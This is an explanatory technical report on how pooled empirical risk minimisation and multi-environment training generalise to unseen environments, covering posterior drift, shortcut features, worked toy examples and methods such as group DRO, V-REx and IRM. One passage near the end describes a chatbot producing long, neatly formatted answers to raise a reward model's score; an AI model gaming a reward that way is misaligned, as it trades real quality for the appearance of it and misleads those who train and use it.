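# Multi-environment training and i.i.d. empirical risk minimisation: how each generalises to unseen environments

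## Environments, hidden parameters and the i.i.d. assumption

Multi-environment training fits a prediction model to data from several sources, such as hospitals, product reviewers, physical systems or video game levels, and keeps a record of which source each example came from. The more common practice is to pool all the examples and fit a single model as if they came from one source. Either practice can produce a model that does well on more data from the same sources. It is harder to do well on a source that was absent from training, such as a hospital that contributed no scans or a new reviewer.

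Models often fail on data from sources they were not trained on. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) collects reports of medical systems that do not carry over from one hospital to other health centres, and of self-driving systems that struggle when the light or the weather changes. Researchers have broadly tried either to find a single predictor that works for every source or to let the model adjust to a new source from a few examples. Comparing either approach with training on the pooled data requires a precise description of what changes between sources, whereas the standard theory of machine learning assumes that nothing changes.

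### Loss, risk and what i.i.d. sampling guarantees

Supervised learning works with pairs (x, y). The input x might be the text of a review and the label y its star rating. A predictor f turns an input into a guess, and a loss function ℓ(f(x), y) puts a number on how bad the guess is. For categories the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one; for numerical labels a common choice is the squared error, (y − f(x))². The risk of f is its expected loss on a stated distribution P:

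R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ], where (x, y) comes from P.

Nobody can compute the risk directly, because nobody knows P. What people have is n training examples, and the average loss on those is the empirical risk:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing, from a class of predictors, the one with the smallest empirical risk. The principle is very general. Vapnik points out in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* that least squares and maximum likelihood are both instances of it.

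The usual reason for expecting a low average loss on old examples to carry over to new ones is the assumption that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Every example comes from the same distribution P, and no example carries information about any other. In *Statistical Learning Theory*, von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) allow P to have any form and the labels to be noisy, but they require P to stay fixed and the draws to be independent. They regard independence as a safe assumption for a large collection of handwritten digits from many people, but as badly violated in drug discovery, where chemists select by hand which compounds to test.

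When the data are i.i.d., Vapnik's theory bounds how far a predictor's risk can exceed its empirical risk, whatever the distribution P. For binary labels, the bound holds with high probability for every predictor in the class at once, and it tightens as the number of examples grows relative to the class's VC dimension (the largest number of points that predictors in the class can label in every possible way).

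This guarantee applies when the predictor is used on further draws from the same P, as when a hospital trains on its own patients and continues to admit the same sort of patients. It does not extend to a second hospital whose patients follow a different distribution, however many patients the first hospital had, because the bound has no term for a change of distribution.

### Two levels of sampling

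An environment is a source of data with its own fixed distribution over pairs (x, y). Environments are often called "domains" and sometimes "tasks". The hidden parameter of an environment, written θ, is the unobserved quantity that makes its distribution differ from those of other environments. It can be one number, such as a reviewer's strictness, or a long list of numbers.

The theory then treats the environment as random too. Each environment's θ comes from a distribution over environments, and the examples in that environment come independently from the distribution that θ fixes. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) applies this model to flow cytometry, which measures physical and chemical properties of individual cells in a blood sample. Before making a diagnosis, a pathologist has to mark which cells are of the relevant type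 (lymphocytes, for leukaemia), usually by drawing boundaries on a series of scatter plots. Each patient is an environment and each cell is an example. The distribution of cells differs from patient to patient, for biological and technical reasons, but nearly every cell type of interest has a known tendency to score high or low on most measurements, so data from past patients can help identify the relevant cells in a new patient.

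Blanchard and colleagues credit this picture to earlier work by Jonathan Baxter, who uses "environment" differently. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011), which first appeared in 2000, the word refers to the whole family of related learning problems together with the distribution over them. Baxter uses "task" for what this report calls an environment.

The smallest problem with both levels is a line through the origin whose slope changes from one environment to the next:

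y = θx + ε.

The input x is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The noise ε has mean 0 and variance 0.25 and is independent of everything else. Each environment has its own slope θ, drawn from a distribution with mean 2 and variance 1. The loss is squared error. This toy problem doesn't resemble any real dataset, but it is simple enough to work out fully by hand.

### Why examples from one environment are not independent

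Suppose a drawer holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it twice. The tosses are independent for a person who knows which coin it is, but not for a person who doesn't. For the second person, each toss has probability ½ of landing heads, but the probability of two heads is ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.41, not the 0.25 that independence would give. This is because the first toss is evidence about which coin was picked, and therefore about how likely the second toss is to land heads.

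Leaving out the environment has the same effect on training data. *Generalization Bounds For Meta-Learning* (2021) gives the general form, in which the joint distribution of several examples from a random environment is a mixture. For two examples z₁ and z₂,

P(z₁, z₂) = E[ P(z₁ | θ) · P(z₂ | θ) ],

with the expectation taken over θ. Independence would require E[P(z₁ | θ)] · E[P(z₂ | θ)], and an average of products is in general different from a product of averages.

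In the toy problem, we can quantify the dependence between examples by multiplying each label by its input. Since x² = 1, the product is xy = θ + xε, which has variance 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Two examples from the same environment share only θ, so their products have covariance 1 and correlation 1/1.25 = 0.8. The correlation is zero between examples from different environments, and also within an environment once θ is known. Deleting the column that records each example's environment does not change the 0.8 correlation, but makes it harder to notice.

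Which part of the i.i.d. assumption fails depends on whether the environments are treated as fixed or random. With fixed environments, the examples are independent but come from different distributions. If the environments are random and unlabelled, every example has the same overall distribution, but examples that share an environment are dependent. Blanchard and colleagues attach to each cell an estimate of its patient's whole cell distribution, and they describe the resulting examples as "neither independent nor identically distributed". The handwritten digits may not be i.i.d. either. If every writer contributes a page, the writer is an environment, and two sevens from one page will resemble each other more than two sevens by different writers.

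Independence does survive one level up, among the environments. The quantity of interest for a new environment is therefore

R(f) = E[ R(f; θ) ],

where R(f; θ) is the risk of f inside the environment with hidden parameter θ, and the expectation again runs over θ. To estimate it, one has as many independent draws as there are environments. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, train on 245,502 Amazon reviews, which sounds like plenty, and it is plenty for learning what the words in a review usually mean. The reviews come from 1,252 reviewers, though, and for the question of how reviewers differ the sample size is 1,252. Their test set consists of 100,050 reviews by 1,334 other people.

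Pooled training is ERM on the data from all environments together, ignoring the environment labels. It minimises the average loss over the pooled data, but the resulting predictor may not suit any particular environment. Multi-environment training is any procedure that uses the environment labels.

### Predators, prey and three different tests

A physical example has the advantage that the hidden parameters are real quantities with known values, which the experimenter can withhold from the learner. The Lotka–Volterra equations describe a population of prey, u, and a population of predators, v:

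du/dt = αu − βuv

dv/dt = δuv − γv.

Prey left alone multiply at rate α, and predators without prey die off at rate γ. Encounters between the two remove prey at rate β and add predators at rate δ. An environment here is one ecosystem with its own rates, and an example is the trajectory of both populations from some starting point.

*Generalizing to New Physical Systems via Context-Informed Dynamics Model* (Kirchmeyer, Yin and colleagues, 2022) sets α = γ = 0.5 throughout and varies β and δ. The nine training environments are all the combinations of β and δ with values from 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Each environment contributes four trajectories, with starting populations drawn uniformly between 1 and 3 and the state recorded every 0.5 units of time up to time 10. Because the environments form a regular grid rather than being drawn at random from a distribution, the two-level picture fits only loosely.

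A model trained on these nine ecosystems can be tested in three ways, whose results are easy to confuse. The mildest test starts a training ecosystem from new populations, which measures ordinary i.i.d. generalisation within each environment. A harder test uses a new in-range environment, one whose hidden parameters lie inside the region that training covered. For example, an ecosystem with β = δ = 0.625 lies inside the square that the grid spans. The third test uses an out-of-range environment, such as an ecosystem with β = 1.125, which lies beyond the grid and requires the model to extrapolate.

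The standard set of new environments in this experiment consists of four ecosystems, with β and δ each equal to 0.625 or 1.125. One is inside the training range and three are outside it, but the paper's main comparison reports a single error figure for all four. Elsewhere, Kirchmeyer and colleagues report the two cases separately, using a much finer grid of 2,601 new ecosystems, with 625 inside the training region and 1,976 outside it. Many papers report only the single figure, so readers have to look up the parameter values to find out what it measures.

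Even when the parameter values are known, whether a new environment lies within the training range may depend on how it is described. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the same nine training ecosystems and adds two new ones, with α = 0.7 and β = 0.8 in one and α = 0.6 and β = 0.7 in the other. Both are out of range, since α was 0.5 in every training environment. But the paper also characterises an environment by the ratios α/β and γ/δ, which give the population sizes at which neither species grows or declines. By these ratios the new ecosystems are in range, with α/β of about 0.88 and 0.86, compared with 0.5 to 1 in training. The individual rates seem the better guide, because the ratios leave out how fast the populations cycle.

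A new environment can fall outside the range of the training environments even when it comes from the same distribution, and with few training environments it often does. In the toy problem, the hidden parameter is a single number, the slope θ. If θ has a continuous distribution and the k training slopes and the new slope are independent, each of the k + 1 slopes is equally likely to be the largest, and equally likely to be the smallest. The new slope therefore falls outside the training range with probability 2/(k + 1), which is 40% for four training environments and 2% for 99.

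There is no general guarantee for environments far outside the training range. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) argues from "no free lunch" results in learning theory that no method can generalise to every possible unknown distribution, so some assumption about the test environments is necessary. In the predator–prey case, the natural assumption is that the equations keep their form and only the rates change.

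### Covariate shift and posterior drift

Any distribution over input-label pairs splits into two factors, P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), where P(x) is how often each input occurs and P(y | x) is how likely each label is given that input. The hidden parameter can affect either factor.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes between environments, but the relation from input to label stays the same. *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation* (2018) gives the example of a disease classifier that is trained on volunteers in a clinical study and later used to screen the general public. The volunteers may well be older or more worried about their health. Covariate shift assumes that two people with identical measurements have the same chance of being ill, whether or not they volunteered.

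Under posterior drift, the posterior P(y | x), the probability of a label given the input, changes across environments. Zhu and colleagues illustrate it with a sentence from a study of age-related bias, "Old people's appearance contains so much lived life." Of five annotators who judged its sentiment, two chose "very positive", two "somewhat positive" and one "very negative". If each annotator is treated as an environment, the input is constant but the correct label depends on the annotator. *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification* (2019) reserves the term for cases where the distribution of inputs is identical across environments. Other authors allow the input distribution and the posterior to change at once.

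Under covariate shift, a single predictor can in principle be right in every environment, but under posterior drift there may be no such predictor. The toy problem is a pure case of posterior drift, since x is −1 or +1 with equal probability in every environment and only the slope changes. Unlabelled inputs from a new environment, however many, give no information about its θ, whereas one labelled pair gives a good deal. Lotka–Volterra combines both kinds of shift, because the rates alter the law of motion and, through it, the populations the system later reaches.

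### Four learning problems with similar names

Several research areas deal with data from more than one environment. They differ in the data they use, which is hard to tell from their names. The table is adapted from one by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, with an added row for meta-learning in its usual few-example form.

| Setup | Labelled training data | What the test environment supplies before prediction | Tested on |
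|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task learning | Several environments | Labelled examples, since it is one of the training environments | New examples from the training environments |
| Domain adaptation | One or more environments | Unlabelled inputs, available during training | That particular environment |
| Domain generalisation | Several environments | No labels, and in the strict version nothing at all | A new environment |
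| Meta-learning | Many environments | A few labelled examples (the adaptation set) | A new environment |

Domain adaptation and domain generalisation differ partly in purpose. According to Zhu and colleagues, adaptation seeks low risk on one fixed target, while generalisation seeks low expected risk on a new environment drawn at random. In practice, some methods don't fit neatly into either category. Blanchard and colleagues' cytometry method, part of the founding work on domain generalisation, uses all of a new patient's unlabelled cells before classifying any of them. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) places methods of this sort between the two areas. Terms for the available data are also confused with terms for the kind of shift. *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013), for example, gives covariate shift as another name for domain adaptation,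 although covariate shift describes how distributions differ and domain adaptation describes what data the learner has.

Meta-learning is the field closest to domain generalisation. *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that meta-learning draws all its tasks from one task distribution, and that a domain can be treated as a special case of a task. In practice, the two differ in the adaptation set. *Learning to Generalize* (2017) describes meta-learning as having a few examples of the target problem and domain generalisation as having none. In the toy problem, only labelled pairs carry information about the slope, so a meta-learner can learn something about a new environment, while a domain-generalisation learner cannot.

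Every row of the table also assumes that each training example is labelled with its environment. Liu and colleagues point out that these labels are often missing. Field ecologists may have no record of the temperature or rainfall behind a series of counts, merging large public datasets tends to erase the record of their sources, and privacy rules can make the labels unavailable in healthcare and finance. Without labels, one can either pool the data or guess the grouping from the data themselves. Liu and colleagues guess the grouping by assigning each trajectory to whichever of several candidate models predicts it best, refitting the models to their new groups, and repeating.

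## How pooled training fails when environments differ

Pooled training can fail on a new environment in two ways, and more data from the same sources fixes neither. Sometimes the right answer for the same input differs between environments, so a single predictor can only compromise. In other cases, one predictor would be right everywhere, but pooled training produces a different one that relies on a feature, usually called a shortcut, that correlates with the label in the training environments but not elsewhere.

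### A compromise that more data cannot improve

In the toy problem, y = θx + ε, the slope θ has mean 2 and variance 1 across environments, and the noise has variance 0.25. Suppose a model predicts wx for some fixed slope w. Since x² = 1, its expected squared error in an environment with slope θ is (θ − w)² + 0.25, and averaging over environments gives

R(w) = (2 − w)² + 1 + 0.25.

The best choice is w = 2, which leaves an error of 1.25. A model given θ would predict θx, leaving only the error of 0.25 from noise. The difference of 1 is the variance of the slopes.

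With k training environments and n examples from each, least squares on the pooled data has an expected error of

1.25 + 1/k + 0.25/(kn)

in a new environment. The last two terms shrink as data accumulate, but the 1.25 stays. A bigger model doesn't help either. The input takes only two values, and the line with slope 2 already predicts the average label at both.

The pooled slope may be wrong in every environment. If half the environments have slope 1 and half have slope 3, the mean is still 2 and the variance still 1, but the pooled slope is off by 1 everywhere. Pooling does much better than always predicting zero, which would give a loss of 5.25, because it learns what the environments have in common, though not how they differ.

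The same calculation works for any problem with squared error. At each input, the best pooled prediction is the expected label averaged over the environments that could have produced that input. Not knowing the environment increases the expected squared error by the variance of the expected label across those environments. The same problem arises with a single model of the nine predator–prey ecosystems, since it has to use one law of motion for all of them.

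### What information about the environment is worth

Zhu and colleagues develop the corresponding theory for classification. Their predictor may receive metadata M about the environment as well as the input. For an annotator, M might be a demographic profile. For a reviewer, it might be other reviews by the same person, without their star ratings. The theory requires that M carry information only about the environment, so that once θ is known, M adds nothing about a particular example.

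There are then three best achievable risks, depending on what the predictor gets to see:

R_pool = E[ 1 − maxₖ P(Y = k | X) ]

R_info = E[ 1 − maxₖ P(Y = k | X, M) ]

R_full = E[ 1 − maxₖ P(Y = k | X, θ) ]

In each case the predictor picks the most probable label given what it has, and the risk is the probability that this label is wrong. The three always stand in the order

R_pool ≥ R_info ≥ R_full.

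The first inequality holds because a predictor that receives M can always ignore it. The second holds because M is redundant once θ is known. The same ordering holds for regression. In the toy problem, suppose the slopes are normally distributed and the metadata is the true slope plus a normal error of variance 1. Combining the metadata with the known mean halves the uncertainty about θ, so the three risks are 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25.

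These are risks of ideal predictors with unlimited data. A model fitted to a finite dataset can do worse with metadata than without, for instance by memorising details of the training environments that don't carry over.

How much does M help? The answer depends on how often the best informed predictor disagrees with the best pooled one, and on how sure it is when it does. Zhu and colleagues define the margin γ(x, m) as the probability of the most likely label minus the probability of the second most likely, given the input and the metadata. They prove that

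E[ γ(X, M) · 1{disagree} ] ≤ R_pool − R_info ≤ P(disagree),

where 1{disagree} is 1 when the two predictors choose different labels and 0 otherwise. Where they agree, M brings no gain. Where they disagree, the informed predictor has the most probable label and the pooled predictor has at best the second most probable, so the pooled predictor loses at least the margin. With only two labels it loses exactly the margin, and the lower bound becomes an equality.

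In a made-up case, half the annotators are lenient and half are strict. Lenient annotators call a sentence positive with probability 0.9, and strict annotators do so with probability 0.2. In the pooled data, the probability of "positive" is 0.55, so the best pooled predictor always answers "positive" and is wrong 45% of the time. A predictor that is given the annotator's type answers "positive" for lenient annotators and "negative" for strict ones. It is wrong 10% and 20% of the time respectively, or 15% on average, which is an improvement of 30 percentage points. The bound gives the same figure, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, because the two predictors disagree only about strict annotators, who are half the total, and the margin there is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

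For a guarantee that applies to a whole class of problems, Zhu and colleagues add two conditions, which together make up their formal definition of posterior drift. The margin must be at least γ for every input and every value of the metadata. And if two values of the metadata are drawn independently for the same input, they must lead to different best labels with probability at least ε (a new use of the letter, unrelated to the noise in the toy problem). Under these conditions,

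R_pool − R_info ≥ γε/2.

The factor of one half comes from comparing two random draws of the metadata. Suppose that, for some input, a share π of the metadata values lead to the label the pooled predictor chooses, so that it disagrees with the informed predictor on the remaining 1 − π. Both draws lead to the pooled predictor's label with probability π², so they lead to different labels with probability at most 1 − π² = (1 + π)(1 − π) ≤ 2(1 − π). The pooled predictor must therefore disagree with the informed one at least ε/2 of the time, and each disagreement adds at least γ to its loss.

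In the annotator example, γ is 0.6, the smaller of the two margins, and ε is 0.5, the chance that two random annotators are of different kinds. The guaranteed gain is therefore 0.15, half the true gain of 0.30. The condition on γ is strict, because a single sentence on which one group of annotators is evenly split reduces γ to zero. The earlier bound has no such condition and is probably more useful for real data.

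### When pooling costs nothing

A change in P(y | x) between environments does not always hurt a classifier. Suppose the strict annotators called a sentence positive with probability 0.7 instead of 0.2. The two groups would still differ, but "positive" would be the best answer for both, so telling the predictor which group it was predicting for would not make it more accurate. With squared error, the same difference would increase the pooled predictor's loss. Whether averaging does harm therefore depends on the loss function as well as the environments.

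Under covariate shift, the most probable label for a given input is the same in every environment, so R_pool = R_info = R_full. Zhu and colleagues prove this equality under the broader assumption that one classifier is optimal in every environment. It also holds when inputs from different environments never overlap, since the input then determines the environment.

Even then, a pooled model can fall short because it is too simple. In an example from the same paper, inputs in one environment lie between 0 and 2 and the label changes sign at 1, while inputs in the other lie between 4 and 6 and the label changes sign at 5. A flexible classifier can classify every input correctly from x alone, but a linear classifier's single threshold can fit only one of the two environments. If 60% of the data come from the first environment, the best threshold is 1, which misclassifies half of the second environment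 and gives an overall error of 20%. A linear classifier that also received the environment as input could move its threshold and make no errors. Using a larger model removes this shortfall but not the 1.25 in the toy problem.

### Annotators, reviewers and drawings

Zhu and colleagues test the theory on three datasets, comparing pooled training with the same training when the metadata is part of the input.

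| Environments | Metadata supplied | Model | Pooled accuracy | Accuracy with metadata | Test environments new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators of sentiment | Demographic profile | BERT | 49.1% | 90.5% | Apparently not |
| Amazon reviewers | 20 other reviews by the same person | nomic-embed | 72.2% | 73.4% | Yes |
| Image styles (PACS) | A phrase such as "a pencil sketch" | DINOv3, small | 91.7% | 93.3% | Yes |
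| Image styles (PACS) | The same | DINOv3, large | 95.4% | 96.2% | Yes |
| Image styles (PACS) | The same | CLIP, large | 98.6% | 98.6% | Yes |

The most striking result comes from the annotator task, which is to predict how a particular person rated the sentiment of a sentence on a five-point scale. Three well-known methods that use environment labels in training but see only the sentence at test time scored between 48.1% and 49.1%, no better than pooling. This fits the theory, since no predictor that uses only the sentence can beat R_pool. Another method, which trains a separate output layer for each annotator and uses the annotators' profiles to weight the layers, reached 54.2%. Adding the annotator's profile to the input, next to the sentence, gave 90.5%.

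However, the test annotators seem to be people the model had already met in training. Zhu and colleagues report 1,481 annotators in the training set and 878 in the test set, but don't say whether the two groups overlap. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, used the same dataset and counted 1,481 annotators in total. If the dataset has only 1,481 annotators, all 878 test annotators must also be in the training set. The split sizes also match those of Deng and colleagues, whose main split has the same people labelling both the training and the test examples.

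The profile has twelve entries, including age, income, education, politics and region. Among 1,481 people, that combination may well identify many individuals. The model also trains on about 40 labelled examples per annotator. The jump from 49.1% to 90.5% may therefore largely measure the benefit of knowing which annotator from the training data is answering, which is closer to R_full than to R_info. It is not evidence that a model can use a demographic profile to predict how a new annotator will label a sentence.

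Deng and colleagues ran both kinds of test, using learned vectors instead of demographic profiles. They gave each annotator a learned vector and a second vector summarising the labels that person had given to other examples. On a sentiment dataset, the two vectors together raised BERT's accuracy from 47.09% to 64.61% for annotators seen in training. When they trained on 70% of the annotators and tested on the remaining 30%, the same vectors lowered accuracy from 43.93% to 37.90%. On four other datasets with many annotators, the loss for new people was under one percentage point. The sentiment result shows that the two tests can give very different answers, but it does not directly apply to demographic profiles, because a new annotator's learned vector has had no training, while their age and politics mean the same as anyone else's. Repeating the profile experiment with the test annotators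 held out would check whether profiles help with new people.

Familiarity may not account for the whole 90.5%, since the learned vectors also identify each annotator but reached only 64.61%. Zhu and colleagues ran ten passes over the data, while Deng and colleagues ran three at a lower learning rate. This could explain part of the gap, but it's unclear how much.

Even so, pooled training still does poorly on this dataset. Deng and colleagues found that always guessing an annotator's most frequent label, without using the sentence, is right 49.47% of the time. Pooled BERT, which is given the sentence but not the annotator's identity, does about equally well. On this dataset, then, the annotator's identity predicts the label about as well as the sentence does.

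The Amazon experiment is a fairer test of generalisation, because none of its test reviewers appear in training. The data come from WILDS, a benchmark collection of datasets in which the shift between training and test arises in real use. Giving the model 20 of a reviewer's other texts raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4%, a gain about the size of the 1.1-point uncertainty the paper reports for the pooled figure. The gain may be small because reviewers differ less in their rating habits than annotators do, or because they differ a lot in ways that their prose doesn't reveal. The theory allows for both, since it bounds the remaining gap, R_info − R_full, in the same way as the first gap, by how often and how confidently a fully informed predictor would disagree. Telling the two explanations apart would take a few star ratings from each new reviewer, which domain generalisation does not allow.

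Reviewers do seem to vary. WILDS ranks the test reviewers by accuracy and reports the figure at the 10th percentile, which was 55.1% for pooled training and 56.4% with the extra reviews. If the pooled model were equally accurate for everyone, at its average of 72%, chance alone would put the 10th percentile at about 66%, given about 75 reviews per person. The average therefore hides much lower accuracy for some reviewers, either because their ratings follow unusual standards or because their reviews are harder to read.

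The third dataset, PACS, consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. Zhu and colleagues trained on three of the styles and tested on the fourth, keeping existing image models fixed and training only a linear classifier on top. Style doesn't change which object a picture shows, so the theory predicts that a phrase naming the style should help only to the extent that the classifier is too limited, and should help less as the model grows. With the CLIP image models, the gain fell from 0.4 points for the small model to zero for the large one, and with DINOv2 it fell from 1.4 points to about 0.3.

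The newest models in the comparison, DINOv3 from 2025, fit the prediction less well. The gain was 1.6 points for the small model, 2.7 for the middle one and 0.8 for the large one. Most of the middle model's gain came from the test on photographs, where accuracy rose from 79.58% to 90.78%. That is a large gain from adding a short phrase when one classifier is supposed to suffice for every style. The paper's explanation, that the classifier is too restricted to do the job from the image features alone, could still account for it, but model size alone is evidently a poor predictor of when the restriction matters.

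### Shortcuts

Averaging hurts when no single predictor is right everywhere. Shortcuts can ruin a pooled model even when one is. A small example adapted from Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, has a label y with one cause and one consequence among the inputs:

y = z₁ + ε₁

z₂ = y + ε₂

All the variables have mean zero. The cause z₁ and the noise ε₁ have variance 1, ε₂ has variance 0.25, and the three are independent. For example, y could be the severity of an illness, z₁ the patient's exposure to its cause, and z₂ the urgency score that staff write on the file. Exposure affects severity in the same way in every hospital, but most hospitals give the sickest patients the highest score, while a few give them the lowest.

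A model that uses only z₁ has an error of 1 in every hospital. Least squares on data from hospitals of the common type puts a weight of 0.2 on z₁ and 0.8 on z₂, which reduces the error to 0.2. These weights minimise empirical risk, and they would work equally well in any new hospital of the same type. In a hospital where the relationship between z₂ and y is reversed, so that z₂ = −y + ε₂, the same weights give an error of 5.96, compared with 2 for predicting zero for every patient.

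The outcome depends on how many hospitals of each type are in the pool.

| Pooled training hospitals | Weight on z₂ | Error where high scores mean severe | Error where low scores mean severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None reversed | 0.80 | 0.20 | 5.96 |
| 10% reversed | 0.50 | 0.32 | 3.10 |
| 50% reversed | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the middle row, new hospitals come from the same mixture as the training hospitals, with 10% reversed. The pooled model's average error is 0.60, well below the 1.00 of the model that ignores the urgency score, so pooled training has minimised the average error as intended. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether errors at the reversed hospitals matter separately, or whether such hospitals are expected to be more common after training.

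The urgency score is also informative in the reversed hospitals. A model given the direction of each hospital's scale could flip the sign where needed and reduce the error to 0.2 everywhere. The modeller can therefore either drop the unreliable feature and accept an error of 1, or learn enough about the new environment to use it properly.

The last row also shows why varied training data can protect a pooled model. With as many hospitals counting down as up, the score has no average relation to severity, and linear regression ignores it. Zheng and Teng argue more generally that a larger shift between training environments brings pooled training closer to the predictor that holds everywhere. In their version of the example, the noise in z₂ varies between environments. If ε₁ has variance b and the variance of ε₂ averages c̄ over equally large environments, a single least-squares fit puts a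 weight of b/(b + c̄) on the shortcut. A few environments with a very noisy z₂ are enough to make that weight small. (The paper instead gives the average of weights fitted to each environment separately, which is larger, but the exact formula supports its conclusion, if anything, more strongly.)

Training data in which the shortcut often fails protects the pooled model, so calling this protection a benefit of distribution shift seems too broad. A shortcut that was equally noisy in every training environment would get the same small weight without any shift. A shift in an unrelated quantity, such as the spread of z₁, would leave the weight unchanged.

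*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) states the danger as a theorem. Where causal equations generate the data, any predictor that uses environment-specific features has a higher worst-case risk than is attainable from the causes alone, and ERM on one training environment will use such features whenever they are available. The second claim is hard to dispute, as the first row of the table illustrates. The proof of the first claim has a gap, because it treats any change in a feature's link to the label as harmful. If staff in a new hospital scored urgency more accurately than those in the training hospitals, the pooled model's error would go down. The theorem also needs the premise that the possible environments include one in which the link weakens badly or reverses. This premise is often plausible, but mathematics alone cannot establish it.

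### Shortcuts in real data

Chest X-rays are the standard medical example. A model can score very well on them by picking up hospital watermarks that correlate with the diagnosis (DeGrave et al., 2021, cited in Fokoué). Fokoué's own example is a pneumonia detector trained on data from several hospitals, one of which took high-resolution images mostly of higher-risk patients. Fine image texture then predicts pneumonia in that hospital but not in the others.

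Pooling can create a shortcut even where no single hospital has one. Suppose 40% of the scans from one hospital show disease and 10% of those from another, and each hospital stamps its own mark on every scan. The mark is constant within each hospital, so it becomes predictive only when the data are pooled. A good probabilistic model trained on the pooled data will start from odds of 2 to 3 for scans with the first mark and 1 to 9 for scans with the second. If a third hospital has a 10% disease rate but uses the same equipment and mark as the first, the model will overstate the odds of disease sixfold for each of its patients. Anything else that reveals the hospital, such as the scanner's contrast or the typical position of the patient, can cause the same error, so removing the mark may not be enough.

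A model trained on pictures from fixed wildlife cameras may similarly learn which animals go with which background, because each camera's pictures share the same one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that pooled training scored 47.2% on photographs from camera sites left out of training. The errors could come from the new backgrounds or from the difficulty of recognising half-hidden animals at night, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributes. Artificial datasets can separate these effects. In one of them, Colored MNIST, the colour of a digit is a deliberately unreliable clue to its label. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured 52.0% for pooled training on this dataset, where guessing between the two labels would score about 50%.

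Language models can have the same problem, and Fokoué discusses two cases. The first is a 2025 experiment by anonymous authors, which linked false statements by language models to accidental associations in their training text. If a family name often occurred with some attribute, the models confidently gave that attribute to people with the name, even when it was wrong. The second is the reward model, which is trained on human ratings to score a chatbot's answers during the chatbot's training. Raters may prefer answers that are long, confident or neatly formatted, and a reward model fitted to pooled ratings can learn to score length and formatting directly. Training itself then creates a new environment, in which the chatbot produces long, neatly formatted answers to raise its score, and these features are no longer reliable signs of quality. Fokoué presents this as a diagnosis and reports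 no measurements of how much of the problem it explains.

Shortcuts and averaging affect benchmark results differently. A shortcut produces a gap between seen and unseen environments. In the urgency example, the error is 0.2 on new patients from the training hospitals and 5.96 in a reversed hospital. Averaging produces hardly any gap. With many training environments, the pooled slope in the toy problem has an error of about 1.25 in both old and new environments, because it fits the old ones poorly too. A benchmark that reports only the drop from seen to unseen environments will therefore miss averaging. Detecting it requires comparing the pooled model with models fitted to individual environments, or looking at the spread in performance between environments, as with the 10th-percentile figure for Amazon reviewers.

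Both checks need the environment labels, as does any attempt to catch a shortcut before deployment. In the training set with 10% reversed hospitals, the urgency score rises with severity in nine out of ten hospitals and falls in the rest. Fitting a separate model to each hospital shows this, but in the pooled data the score only looks somewhat noisy.

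## Training one predictor to hold in every environment

Fitting a separate model to each hospital can show that the urgency score is unreliable, but someone then has to compare the models and decide which features to drop. This is feasible with two inputs but not with the pixels of an X-ray. Several methods therefore build the comparison between environments into the training loss. They still produce a single predictor, which receives only the input x in a new environment.

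### Three objectives

Write Rₑ(f) for the risk of a predictor f in training environment e. When the environments are equally large, pooled training minimises the average of these risks. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest of them:

minimise maxₑ Rₑ(f).

If a new environment is a mixture of the training environments, its risk is a weighted average of theirs and cannot exceed the largest. Group DRO minimises that largest risk, on the assumption that new environments will be no more extreme than such mixtures. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) prove in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that, under mild conditions, the group DRO solution is a stationary point (where the gradient is zero) of some weighted average of the training environments' risks. In effect, group DRO is pooling with weights that the method determines.

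V-REx, short for variance risk extrapolation, comes from a 2020 paper by Krueger and colleagues. It adds a penalty for unequal risks:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(f) + λ · Varₑ(Rₑ(f)).

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. A predictor that depends on an unreliable feature is more accurate in environments where that feature predicts well, so its risk varies between environments. The penalty is based on the assumption that a good predictor is about equally accurate everywhere. If labels are noisier in some hospitals than in others, even the right predictor has unequal risks, and V-REx will push training away from it.

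Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, avoids that assumption. It splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk than w.

The problem has two levels, because checking the constraint for any candidate Φ means finding the best classifier in each environment. With squared error, the constraint requires the expected label given Φ(x) to be the same in every environment where that value of Φ(x) occurs. The amount of noise around that expected label may differ.

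Solving the two-level problem directly is impractical for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues derive an approximation, IRMv1. They first replace the constraint with a penalty. The distance between w and each environment's best classifier seems a natural choice, but it behaves badly: as Φ shrinks an unreliable feature towards zero, the best classifier compensates with an ever larger coefficient, and the penalty jumps when the feature finally disappears. The gradient of the environment's risk with respect to w has no such jump, and for a convex loss and a linear classifier it is zero exactly when w is optimal. Finally, Φ can absorb any rescaling of w, so w can stay fixed at the number 1 while Φ becomes the whole predictor:

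minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (d/dw Rₑ(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ].

The penalty is zero if multiplying all the predictions by a constant would not reduce the risk in any environment.

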